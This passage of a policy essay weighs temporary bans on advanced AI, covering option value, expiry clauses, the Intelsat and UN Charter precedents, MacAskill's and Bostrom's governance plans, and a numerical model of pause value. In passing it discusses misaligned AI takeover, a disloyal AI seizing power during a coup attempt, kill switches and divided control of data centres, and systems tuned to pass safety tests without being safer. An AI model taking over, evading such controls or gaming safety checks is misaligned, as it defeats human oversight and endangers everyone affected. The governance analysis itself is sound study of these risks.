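| Ban for ten years and build safeguards | 1% | 5% | 6% |
| Ban for ten years, then a scramble to restart | 1% | 9% | 10% |

The ban lowers the risk of lock-in by about two percentage points if people use the time well and raises it by about two points if they don't. An advocate might compare the ban's 1 per cent with the 8 per cent for deploying now and wrongly claim a gain of seven points. An opponent makes the opposite mistake by quoting the 1 per cent as the harm done by the ban without subtracting the risk from coups it might prevent.

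Both sides also tend to ask for more evidence from their opponents than from themselves. Nobody has seen an AI-enabled coup or chip inspections growing into a world police state. Each forecast describes possible steps and people with a motive to take them. Anyone who gives one outcome a 2 per cent probability on that basis should give the other a similar probability if its forecast has about as many doubtful steps. Existing data should also count equally for both sides, and neither the research on East Germany nor the WildChat study shows a permanent effect.

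The effect of a restriction has to be assessed separately for each route to lock-in. A worldwide ban on more capable AI would do much to postpone coups by machine armies and a race to colonize space. It would do less about the replacement of workers and hardly anything about chatbots that repeat people's opinions, since existing models can already do both. Where a narrower measure, such as an audit for secret loyalties, would remove most of a risk, the ban should be credited only with reducing the risk that remains.

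The risks also overlap. If people gradually lose control to AI systems, an assessor can count the loss as launch risk or as lock-in from proceeding, but not as both. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* argues that attempting a coup with AI makes it easier for a disloyal system to take power, because whoever attempts it has to trust the AI with great power and can't easily use other people to keep it in check. If that is right, a measure that prevents coups also lowers launch risk. A restriction that left one government with the only advanced AI could raise both launch risk and the risk of a coup.

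## Designing a restriction that can be ended

Whether a temporary ban lowers or raises the risk of lock-in depends partly on how easily people can end it. Economists call the extra value of keeping choices open while people learn more "option value."

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analyzes the choice between building on wild land and waiting. An owner who leaves the land alone this year can still build next year, but nobody can restore a wilderness after building on it. If people may soon learn how valuable the wilderness is, waiting can be the better choice even when building looks profitable on average.

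### A two-period example

The same reasoning applies to launching superintelligence. Suppose a system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. If it is safe, launching it now brings benefits worth 10 units over the next ten years and 90 units after that. If it is dangerous, launching it at any time causes a loss of 200 units. During a ten-year wait, researchers would find out whether it is safe.

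| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 | 40 |
| Never launch | | 0 |
| Launch in ten years, whatever researchers find | 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 200 | 32 |
| Wait ten years, then launch only if safe | 0.8 × 90 | 72 |

Waiting to learn is worth 32 units more than launching now, although a planner who compared only the first two rows would launch now. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separates two sources of the value of waiting. Being able to launch later is worth 32 units even if nobody learns anything. Learning adds another 40, because it removes a 20 per cent chance of losing 200. Launching now is right only if its advantage over never launching exceeds the sum of these two values.

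The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, points out that delay gains nothing if further research cannot reduce the uncertainty. In the example, waiting without learning is worth 8 units less than launching now. If researchers never mistook a safe system for a dangerous one, waiting would be worthwhile only if they had more than a 20 per cent chance of recognising a dangerous one.

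If the system had less than about a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, launching now would be better even if the research were certain to succeed and the ban were certain to end.

### When the restriction is hard to reverse

So far the example assumes that the government can lift the ban after ten years. A permanent ban would be worth nothing, so if the ban has a probability q of becoming permanent, waiting is worth (1 − q) × 72. Launching now is worth 40, which is more than waiting once q exceeds 44 per cent. If a permanent ban also meant a tyranny as bad as a failed launch, this threshold would fall to 12 per cent. If, in addition, researchers could recognise only half of all dangerous systems, it would fall to 5 per cent.

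Option value can therefore count against restricting AI early. Suppose nobody will be able to build superintelligence for ten years. A government that adopts a permanent ban today gives up the chance to learn whether it needs one. It could instead prepare the means to enforce a ban and decide later whether to adopt it, provided that it would notice the danger in time to act.

The OECD describes a similar conflict in climate policy. Governments that delay cutting emissions avoid spending money they could never recover, but the warming that happens in the meantime may be permanent too. Option value is a reason to prefer the choice that is easier to undo, but people disagree about which choice that is for AI.

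The ability to end a restriction is only one part of the decision to impose it. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests that found option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than estimating the forests' ordinary benefits correctly. For AI, a wrong estimate of launch risk could easily matter more than a badly written expiry clause.

### Expiry dates and conditions for lifting

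An expiry date matters most when the members of a control regime disagree. Suppose a council needs a two-thirds vote to act, and its members are evenly split. A restriction with no end date would stay in force because its opponents lack the votes to repeal it. If the same restriction had an expiry date, it would end because its supporters lack the votes to renew it. An expiry date makes a restriction less likely to remain after it has lost support, but more likely to end while people still need it. If each renewal has an 80 per cent chance of passing, the restriction has a 41 per cent chance of surviving four of them.

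The council could make renewal harder over time by requiring a simple majority at first and a two-thirds majority after ten years. It could also vote two years before the expiry date, so that nobody has to choose in the final week between an extension and a sudden end.

If the conditions for lifting a restriction are published, people can check whether they have been met. Earlier moratoria often ended quickly when somebody could meet the condition by completing a specific task. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes such conditions for an AGI project run by the US government. At each formal checkpoint, developers would have to present a safety case, an evidence-based argument that continuing is safe. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could refuse permission to train the next model.

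Conditions for ending a restriction are hard to write in advance, and even a precise one may test the wrong thing. Developers may also learn to pass the tests without making their systems safer. Whoever judges the evidence should not depend on the restriction for a job or a budget. The rules should also specify what happens if the evidence stays unclear, such as a fresh vote after three inconclusive reviews.

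### Keeping useful AI legal

Restricting only the most capable systems reduces the benefits lost by waiting. In the example, a safe system launched now would bring benefits worth 10 units in the first decade. If permitted systems could reliably supply half of that during the wait, waiting would be worth 77 units instead of 72. Inspectors would also have fewer places to visit.

The limit is hard to set because a limit on computing power becomes outdated as methods improve, and a limit on abilities needs reliable tests. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) suggests restricting mainly the ability to do AI research, while encouraging AI that helps with forecasting and ethical deliberation. This would leave a lot of useful work legal, but Forethought is unsure whether such a selective restriction is technically feasible.

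Exemptions for medicine and science would protect some of the benefits that people alive today have most reason to want. They would also give developers a reason to label large general models as medical or scientific, since such models could be useful for designing drugs. Regulators should therefore base exemptions on tests of what a system can do, not on its stated purpose. A narrow model of proteins could then qualify easily, while a general system trained on medical data might not.

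### Dividing control and limiting inspectors

If one government controls enforcement, the others may be unable to stop it from misusing that power. Technical measures can help divide control. For example, Bostrom suggests giving several countries cryptographic keys and designing data centres to run only while enough of those countries keep sending signed approval.

The risk of a wrongful halt depends heavily on how many countries it takes to halt the data centres. Suppose nine countries hold keys, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of withholding approval for a bad reason. If any one of them can halt the data centres, the chance of a wrongful halt is nearly 9 per cent a year. If it takes three, the chance is below 1 in 10,000, provided that the countries act independently. But requiring more countries makes it harder to stop a project that has become dangerous. Members should therefore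 decide separately how many approvals it takes to start dangerous work, to halt it and to end the restriction.

States outside the arrangement need a reason not to undermine it. MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) proposes offering them cheap access to AI, trade in AI products and a share of the profits if they stop training frontier models. These benefits could also make the arrangement harder to end, because governments that came to depend on the payments would have a reason to keep it going.

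Limits on what inspectors may collect have to be in place from the start, because nobody can be sure of destroying every copy of data that officials already hold. Inspectors could count chips and measure electricity use without reading researchers' messages, and delete their records after a fixed period. Cheats will hide work where inspectors cannot look, but an independent court could allow a wider search when there is specific evidence of a violation.

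Hastings-Woodhouse recommends research on building regulatory controls into chips. These controls might reduce the need for intrusive inspections, but they could remain in the hardware after the law changed. A design that let members permanently disable them would be easier to reverse, but also more tempting to attack.

### How Intelsat changed its terms

Intelsat, an international organisation, built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) presents the organisation as a model for building AGI jointly.

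The United States had the technology to build the network alone, but its government wanted a quick victory in the space race and influence in poorer countries. It feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a system that served only rich countries. In August 1962 Congress created the company COMSAT to set up a global system with other countries. Two years later, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed interim agreements.

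Votes depended on each country's expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent. New members could reduce its share, but never below 50.5 per cent. For 14 kinds of important decision, the United States also needed the support of other members with at least 12.5 per cent of the vote, so some European countries had to agree. On some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so Europe could delay those decisions but not block them permanently.

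In return for these favourable terms, the United States promised to negotiate permanent ones later. The interim agreements required Intelsat's governing committee to report on the options and the US government to call a conference. The committee reported in December 1968, and the conference opened the following February. The talks took more than two years and needed a compromise proposal from Japan and Australia. The new agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the US vote at 40 per cent, took management of the system away from COMSAT, and set out a procedure for starting separate regional networks.

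The interim agreements had no expiry date and stayed in force until the new ones replaced them, so the United States could probably have kept its majority longer by stalling. It had wanted control mainly over the early decisions, especially the choice of satellite, and had expected its technological lead to shrink. Intelsat later lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

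### Why the UN review conference never met

The United Nations Charter of 1945 let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China each veto any non-procedural Security Council decision. The veto was close to inevitable, according to van der Merwe and Hadshar's *Research note on the UN Charter*. The US Congress insisted on one, and the great powers could block smaller countries' amendments during the drafting. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, a 2024 law article, treats the veto as avoidable.

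Many smaller countries accepted the veto reluctantly. Australia, Poland and most Latin American states regarded it as a temporary measure that would be tested for ten years, according to the Stimson Center's *UN Charter Day Discussion*. The Global Governance Forum's *The 2024 UN “Summit of the Future”* quotes the German diplomat Georg Witschel, who considers the prospect of a review conference a major reason these countries accepted the veto.

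Article 109 of the Charter guaranteed them less than that. If no review conference had met within ten years, the General Assembly had to put a proposal to call one on its agenda. Calling it took a simple majority of the Assembly and the votes of any seven of the Security Council's 11 members, so no permanent member could veto the conference. But any amendment needed ratification by two-thirds of all members, including all five permanent members of the Council.

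The vote came due in 1955. The US State Department's confidential *Position Paper Prepared in the Bureau of International Organization Affairs*, from that year, shows that the United States wanted to decide in principle without setting a date. It did not want a conference in 1956, a presidential election year. Outside the Soviet bloc, Britain and France most strongly opposed an immediate decision, and diplomats expected the Soviet Union to refuse to ratify any change to the veto. The US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Mission* records that British officials circulated a draft calling for a conference "at an appropriate time".

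The Assembly adopted that wording in November 1955 and appointed a committee of all UN members to consider when and where to hold the conference. After each of the committee's reports, the Assembly voted that the right time had not yet come (Bellion-Jourdan 2026, *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review*). The committee stopped meeting in the late 1960s. The conference has still not taken place, though a coalition has been campaigning for one since 2025.

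Bellion-Jourdan thinks too much attention to the veto and the Cold War may have prevented the meeting, and that a better negotiating process could make one possible. He may be right about the meeting, but no process can remove the veto without the consent of the five permanent members of the Security Council, which hold it. They have accepted other changes, such as an increase in the number of rotating members from six to ten, but they kept their vetoes.

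### What made the difference

Intelsat's agreements required the United States to call a conference and listed principles for the new terms, while Article 109 of the UN Charter guaranteed only a vote on whether to hold a conference. Better wording might have produced a UN conference, but it probably wouldn't have ended the veto.

The cases differed mainly in how many governments had to give up power and how much they stood to lose. One government had to accept fewer votes in a satellite business, as other countries were becoming able to build their own satellites. To end the veto, five governments would each have had to give up protection against sanctions and military action. If each had an independent 50 per cent chance of agreeing, there would have been about a 3 per cent chance of all five agreeing.

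Two cases are too few to establish which of these differences mattered most. Forethought picked Intelsat because it looked like a promising model, so the cases are not a random sample either. In both, members wanted to redistribute votes, and neither organisation was enforcing a ban on a dangerous technology.

Intelsat may also be a poor guide to how the United States would behave with AGI. The United States gave up votes in Intelsat when other countries could increasingly match the organisation's technology. With AGI, the US lead might grow during the interim period. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might then be less willing to give up later influence in return for early control.

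### MacAskill's international project

MacAskill proposes a joint project with nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, while the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany supply essential parts of the chip industry. The project would pay one or more companies to build AGI. Members could not train other models with more than 10²⁷ operations unless the project approved the training and could check that the models would not automate much AI research. That limit is a thousand times MIRI's.

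The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, in exchange for more control over when to stop and start.

His draft treaty follows Intelsat in being an interim arrangement, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. But it also repeats the main weakness of Article 109. Amendments need two-thirds of the vote, and the United States would own 52 per cent of the project and hold the same share of votes, so no new terms could pass without its consent. The draft does not specify what happens if the deadline passes without agreement. A better rule would cut the US share to, say, 40 per cent on that date unless members agreed otherwise, so that the United States would no longer benefit from stalling.

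Another problem is that the voting rules might let the United States make even major decisions alone. Companies could buy up to 23 per cent of the project but would get no votes. If they bought the full 23 per cent, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent. That would be enough if the threshold is two-thirds of the votes that countries hold. In MacAskill's summary of the plan, major decisions also need the consent of two-thirds of the founding members, which would prevent this, but the draft treaty leaves that requirement out.

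The physical safeguards are more promising. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them without the consent of two-thirds of the founders. This would give the smaller members far more bargaining power than small states had at the UN in 1955.

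But those safeguards might not hold for five years after AGI. If superintelligence arrived in that time, whoever controlled it might find a way around them before negotiations began. The deadline would be safer if it came before the project built anything much more capable than AGI. MacAskill offers the plan tentatively, as part of a line of research he does not expect to continue, and concentration of power is one of his main worries.

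### Bostrom's Open Global Investment model

In 2025 Bostrom proposed Open Global Investment, a way to share control of AGI through ordinary companies. One or more companies would build AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy shares. The government of the host country, probably the United States, would set the safety rules. He intends the model mainly for the period before full superintelligence.

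The safety rules would be fairly easy to reverse. The host government could halt development until a company met a standard, then allow development to resume, without creating a worldwide enforcement body. If several companies took part, no single project would have a monopoly.

Ownership would be much harder to change. To attract investors, governments would promise not to nationalise the companies or impose special taxes on them. The companies could also place data centres abroad to make seizure harder. If AGI came to produce most of the world's wealth, these protections could fix the initial distribution for a very long time. To change it, a later government would have to break the promises that had attracted the investors.

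Bostrom replies that the realistic alternatives may be worse. A project owned by the US government would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's population. He compares it with worldwide share ownership using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. The US project would score about 0.96 even if all Americans had equal stakes, while worldwide share ownership probably scores between 0.90 and 0.92. That is only slightly more equal, and people in poor countries would still own very little unless governments or charities bought shares for them.

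| Design choice | MacAskill's project | Open Global Investment |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry unless renewed | A deadline for new terms, but no expiry | None for ownership |
| Published conditions | A safety policy that members agree on later | The host government decides |
| Limits on the most capable systems only | Yes, above 10²⁷ operations | The host government decides |
| Medical and scientific exemptions | Smaller models stay legal; the project can approve larger ones | Only needed if the host government bans such work |
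| Divided control | Weighted votes, kill switches and divided models | Shareholders, the host government and possibly shared keys |
| Benefits for outsiders | 10 per cent of equity reserved for countries that comply, plus access and trade | Anyone with money can buy shares |
| Limits on inspectors | None specified | None specified |

MacAskill's project is easier to renegotiate in theory, but it creates a monopoly that may be able to refuse new terms. Open Global Investment can avoid a monopoly, but it gives investors around the world a financial reason to oppose any long pause.

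### The cost of reversibility

Making a restriction easier to lift also makes it easier to lift too soon. Generals who fear that a rival's army is getting ahead, or companies that are losing money, may not wait for safety researchers to finish.

The two-period example gives a rough estimate of this tradeoff. Suppose the restriction collapses just before the researchers report, and the government launches the system unchecked. The value of waiting then falls by 40 units, from 72 to 32. If the restriction instead becomes a permanent tyranny as bad as a failed launch, the value falls by 272, from 72 to −200. A clause that makes early collapse ten percentage points less likely is therefore worth adding only if it raises the risk of permanent tyranny by less than about 1.5 points.

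For someone who thinks the system has a 50 per cent chance of being dangerous, the limit is about 4 points. People who expect a launch to end in disaster have more reason to accept a restriction that is hard to lift, which helps explain why Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no end date, while MacAskill wants major laws to lapse unless legislators renew them.

An expiry date also lets developers wait out the restriction, building up an overhang and preparing a huge training run for the first legal day. Threats of punishment weaken as the date approaches. A state that cheats six months before the end has at most six months of membership benefits to lose, unless the penalties continue afterwards. Leaving out the date removes these problems but makes an indefinite ban more likely.

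Members could instead fix the date of the decision and, if they chose to end the restriction, lift it in stages. If MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations doubled every six months, it would rise a hundredfold in a little over three years. Researchers could test each generation of models before the next was trained, and stockpiled chips would be less useful on the first day of the process. But inspectors would need to keep their powers until the last stage, so the enforcement body would outlast the decision to end the restriction by several years.

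## Working through a proposal with numbers

Suppose that the United States, China and most other countries with large data centres agree to a ten-year ban on training AI systems more capable than today's best. People can keep using existing AI, safety research continues, armies must follow the same rules, and the agreement lapses unless its members renew it. The proposal is hypothetical, its numbers are illustrative, and the calculation that combines them does not come from a published model.

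Its closest real counterpart is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, research on aligning and controlling AI would continue throughout the delay. The group calls a complete and permanent pause "Plan S" and does not recommend it.

### Adding the regime to the formula

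The long-run formula multiplies the chance of surviving the wait by the chance of surviving the launch. A control regime adds two more risks. Let q be the chance that creating the regime causes a permanent loss at the outset, for instance because the treaty leaves one government with an unchecked monopoly. Let k be the yearly chance that the regime causes such a loss while it lasts. If superintelligence is launched after t years, the chance of a good long-run future is

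V(t) = (1 − q) × e^(−(h+k)t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))

As before, h is the yearly background risk, p₀ is the launch risk today, and r is the rate at which that launch risk falls. Launching now requires no regime or waiting, so its value is 1 − p₀.

For the invented proposal, let launch risk start at 20 per cent and fall by a tenth of its value each year. Let h and k both be 0.1 per cent a year, and q 1 per cent. After ten years the three factors are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.93, so the chance of a good future is their product, about 0.90. Launching now gives a chance of 0.80, so on these numbers the ten-year pause raises it by about ten percentage points.

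The break-even value of q is

q* = 1 − (1 − p₀) / [e^(−(h+k)t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))]

which here is about 12 per cent. Someone who thinks the treaty has a greater chance than that of causing a permanent loss at the start should oppose it.

Of the two regime risks, q multiplies everything else, so it determines whether a pause is worthwhile but not how long the best pause is. The other, k, adds to background risk, so it makes any delay less attractive and shortens the best one.

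### How far the answer moves

The table uses a constant background risk of 0.1 per cent a year. The last two columns give the highest q at which a pause is still better than launching now, first for a pause of the best length and then for a ten-year pause.

| Launch risk today | Yearly fall in launch risk | k per year | Best delay | Limit on q, best delay | Limit on q, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
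| 20% | 10% | 0 | 29 years | 17% | 13% |
| 5% | 10% | 0 | 16 years | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 10% | 1% | 7 years | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| 20% | 1% | 0 | 79 years | 4.8% | 1.4% |
| 75% | 10% | 0 | 42 years | 74% | 66% |
| 5% | 10% | 1% | launch now | none | none |

The limit on q can't exceed the launch risk, p₀, because a pause can't prevent more loss than the launch would have caused. People who put p₀ at 5 per cent therefore have to be very confident in the treaty to support it, while people who put it at 75 per cent can accept a treaty that is more likely than not to go wrong. Much of their disagreement about tyranny comes from their different estimates of p₀.

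The 79-year delay in the fourth row is doubtful because it assumes that the regime carries no risk in any of those years. If k were above about 0.15 per cent a year, launching now would be better than any delay, even with q at zero. If launch risk falls by 10 per cent a year instead, k can reach about 2.5 per cent a year before launching now becomes the better choice. Fast safety progress therefore makes a proposal much less sensitive to mistakes about the regime's risk.

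### Where the inputs could come from

Published estimates of launch risk measure different things. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) lists three: the AI Futures Project's 75 per cent for a full-speed takeoff, Samotsvety Forecasting's 25 per cent for a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, and medians of 5 to 10 per cent in surveys of AI researchers. The estimate for 2100 already includes the effect of whatever delays and safety work the forecasters expect, so it isn't the risk of launching now. The AI Futures Project offered its 75 per cent "for the sake of example". For launch risks between 5 and 75 per cent, the limit on q for the best delay ranges from 2.6 to 74 per cent, and nearly everyone's estimate of q falls within that range.

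The rate of safety progress has weaker support. Gan writes that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the hazard, then calculates the rate implied by one set of judgements. In the AI Futures Project's example, strict risk assessments cut the 75 per cent figure to about 40 per cent. If a twelve-month pause at the start of the takeoff accounted for the whole difference, each month of research would remove 8.3 per cent of all later danger, or about 64 per cent a year. One year at that rate would reduce the danger roughly as much as ten years at the table's rate of 10 per cent a year.

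That would greatly strengthen the case for short pauses, but it is an inference from two example figures and an assumption about how they are connected. It also applies to a period when AI already does all the software engineering, so it is weak evidence about research today. An assessor should try values of r that differ by at least a factor of ten.

The uncertainty about r matters even more when a treaty sets a safety standard instead of a date. Suppose members agree to lift the pause once launch risk has fallen from 20 to 2 per cent. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, they would wait 22 years, and if it falls by 1 per cent a year, they would wait 229. Gan finds the same conflict between safety and delay over a period of months. In his model, if the productivity of safety research is below 57 per cent of the fitted value, no rule can keep the monthly danger under his chosen ceiling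 and the delay within a year.

Background risk could be very low. A commenter on the forum post *What is the risk level below which you'd be OK with unpausing AI?* puts the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion, some 170 million times lower than the table's figure for all causes. This estimate leaves out engineered pandemics, which may be a larger danger. If total background risk were that small, the best delay in the table's first row would grow from 29 years to about 209. The verdict on a ten-year pause would hardly change, since its limit on q would rise only from 13 to 14 per cent.

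Background risk could also be much higher than 0.1 per cent, because a pause on training leaves existing AI running. Gan separates the danger of increasing capability further, which a pause stops, from the danger of having a given model in use, which continues during the pause. He assumes each is half the total. A year's pause at the beginning of his scenario carries a risk of about 1.8 per cent from the models already in use. At the very end, the risk from models in use is about 45 per cent a month, so a pause that late would also have to take the latest models out of service. These numbers depend on the 75 per cent assumption, but the distinction between the two dangers holds without it and qualifies Bostrom's case for pausing late.

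Regime risk has no usable estimate. Caplan's 5 per cent guess for a lasting world tyranny, which wasn't about an AI treaty, comes to about 0.005 per cent a year, one two-hundredth of the 1 per cent in the table. It is therefore better to use the formula to calculate the limit on q, and then judge whether this particular treaty could plausibly exceed it. Design features such as divided control and outside inspection matter because they lower q and k.

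### Lock-in after a launch

A launch that avoids an AI catastrophe can still let a person or a state take permanent control. We can include this risk by multiplying the value of each option by the chance that nobody takes such control. The earlier comparison used lock-in risks of 8 per cent for deploying now, 5 per cent after a pause spent building safeguards, and 9 per cent after a pause that ends in a scramble.

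If launch risk is 20 per cent, the pause scores higher than launching now (74 per cent), whether it comes with safeguards (86) or a scramble (82). If launch risk is only 5 per cent, launching now (87.4 per cent) scores lower than the pause with safeguards (90.6) but higher than the pause with a scramble (86.8). For someone who thinks launch risk is low, the case for the treaty depends mostly on whether governments use the ten years to guard against coups.

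### Losses that are less than total

The formula treats every permanent loss as if it destroyed all future value. Where that overstates the loss, an assessor can multiply each probability by the share of value lost, which is accurate enough when the risks are small. If a permanent control regime would leave the future 40 per cent as good as it could have been, the share lost is 60 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance of that regime counts as a 6 per cent chance of losing everything. The same adjustment applies to an AI-run future that has some value. For a regime worse than extinction, the share lost would be above 100 per cent.

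The right share to enter depends on one's moral view. Bostrom notes that people could accept an even higher chance of misaligned superintelligence than his 97 per cent, since it might not kill everyone. Suppose AI has a 40 per cent chance of taking over, and half of humanity would die if it did. Someone counting deaths among people alive today would enter 20 per cent, while someone concerned with the long-term future would enter nearly 40 per cent, because the survivors would have permanently lost control.

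### Pauses that run over

If a planned ten-year pause lasted 40 years, the chance of a good long-term outcome would rise slightly under the proposal's numbers, from 90 to 91 per cent, because safety research would continue and the regime is fairly safe. But the delay would be terrible for people alive today, since more than a third of them would die before the launch.

A harsher regime changes the long-run result too. If k is 1 per cent a year, the ten-year pause scores 82.5 per cent and the 40-year pause 63.6 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for launching now. The treaty would then be a mistake if the chance of overrun were greater than about 13 per cent.

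The calculation has to average the outcomes of the possible pauses, not their lengths. With a 15 per cent chance that the pause lasts 40 years, the average length is 14.5 years, and putting that into the formula gives 80.7 per cent, which favours the treaty. Averaging the two outcomes gives 79.7 per cent, which does not favour it. A pause that might never end belongs in q or k and shouldn't be counted again among the overruns.

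### The same pause for people alive today

The table below compares the person-affecting and long-run answers for the invented proposal. It is based on the present death rate of about 0.75 per cent a year and the assumption that a permanent loss from the regime is as bad as death.

| What is measured | 20% launch risk: now | 20% launch risk: pause | 5% launch risk: now | 5% launch risk: pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
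| Chance of a good long-run future | 80% | 90% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| Average years left, if success means 1,400 | 1,120 | 1,182 | 1,330 | 1,248 |
| Average years left, if success adds 20 | 48 | 54 | 57 | 56 |

At a launch risk of 20 per cent, the pause is better by all three measures, so people can support it without settling the moral question. The best length still depends on whose interests are counted, and is about 23 years for the long-term future and nine for people alive today. Ten years is close to the shorter figure and achieves about four-fifths of the long-run gain, so it is a reasonable compromise.

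At 5 per cent the views conflict. The pause helps the long-term future by a third of a percentage point, which is smaller than any plausible error in the inputs. It also means that people alive today lose an average of 82 years each if success would stop ageing, or about one year if success would add only 20 years to their lives.

### Acting when unsure which view is right

One way to decide is to follow whichever moral view seems more likely to be correct. This is simple, but it ignores how much is at stake. A person who thinks the person-affecting view is 51 per cent likely to be correct would launch now even if the loss to future generations were enormous.

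Another way is to weigh each view's gains and losses by the probability that the view is right, though a common unit is hard to find. Take the case where the launch risk is 5 per cent and the views conflict. Suppose that survival leads to 100 trillion more lives, as it would if humanity lasted a million years at its present size. Raising the chance of survival by about a third of a percentage point is then worth about 350 billion lives. The loss to people alive today is equivalent to about 0.5 billion people missing out on the new medicine. If one future life counts as much as one such person, anybody who gives the impersonal view more than about a 0.14 per cent chance of being right should support the pause.

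That method lets a view prevail merely because more is at stake according to it. The alternative is to score both views on the same scale, with certain success worth 100 points and immediate extinction worth zero. The pause then gains 0.35 points on the impersonal view and loses 5.9 on the other, so a supporter would need to be about 94 per cent confident in the impersonal view. This seems fairer, but it ignores the fact that one view counts far more people. The confidence required is 0.14 per cent under the first method and about 94 per cent under the second, so the choice of method largely determines whether the pause is justified.

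Bargaining avoids the need for a common unit. A representative of each view could look for a proposal that both prefer to launching now. A shorter, later pause may qualify. If researchers with access to the finished system could nearly halve launch risk in 16 months, as Bostrom assumes, and the regime carried the same risks as before, the chance of a good long-run future would rise from 95 to 96 per cent. People alive today would gain about four years each instead of losing 82. That is a tiny gain on 1,330 years, and a slightly riskier treaty would eliminate it. But looking for a proposal of this kind is more useful than arguing over how to weigh present people against future people, and governments are used to negotiating in this way.

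### Errors that reverse the answer

Double counting is the easiest mistake. A regime with k at 1 per cent a year has about a 9.5 per cent chance of causing a permanent loss over ten years. In the example with 20 per cent launch risk, the pause still scores 83 per cent if q is zero. If an assessor reads about the same tyranny in two papers and enters the 9.5 per cent again as q, the score falls to 75 per cent and the assessor rejects a treaty that was worth having. Counting an AI takeover twice causes the opposite mistake, because it makes launching now look worse than it is.

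Another error is to treat the inputs as independent. If making AI safe is hard, launch risk is probably high and safety research probably slow. Suppose launch risk is equally likely to be 5 or 35 per cent, and its yearly fall is equally likely to be 1 or 19 per cent. If the two are unrelated, the limit on q for a ten-year pause is about 10 per cent. If the high risk always goes with the slow progress, the limit is 3.7 per cent, because the pause then removes only a small share of the risk when the risk is high. A treaty with a q of 5 per cent is within the first limit but exceeds the second. The regime's own risks are also linked, since stricter inspections make cheating less likely but can raise k.

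The most common error in public argument is to compare an ideal pause with a realistic race, or an ideal race with a realistic pause. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sets out options between a pause and a race. Strong international cooperation might give ten years for safety work. The US government acting alone might give one to three years, and a company ahead of its competitors could use a lead of two to nine months. A country that rejects a treaty can therefore still have some time for safety work.

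The AI Futures Project's example figures show how much this matters. With launch risk at 75 per cent in a full-speed race, a ten-year pause that works perfectly is better than racing as long as q is below 66 per cent. The group thinks domestic rules might cut the risk to about 40 per cent, and the pause is better than that alternative only if q is below 18 per cent. If the pause also has an even chance of collapsing after three years, it scores 59 per cent even with q at zero, against 60 for the domestic rules. A pause followed by the same domestic rules might well beat both, so an assessor should include that option in the comparison.
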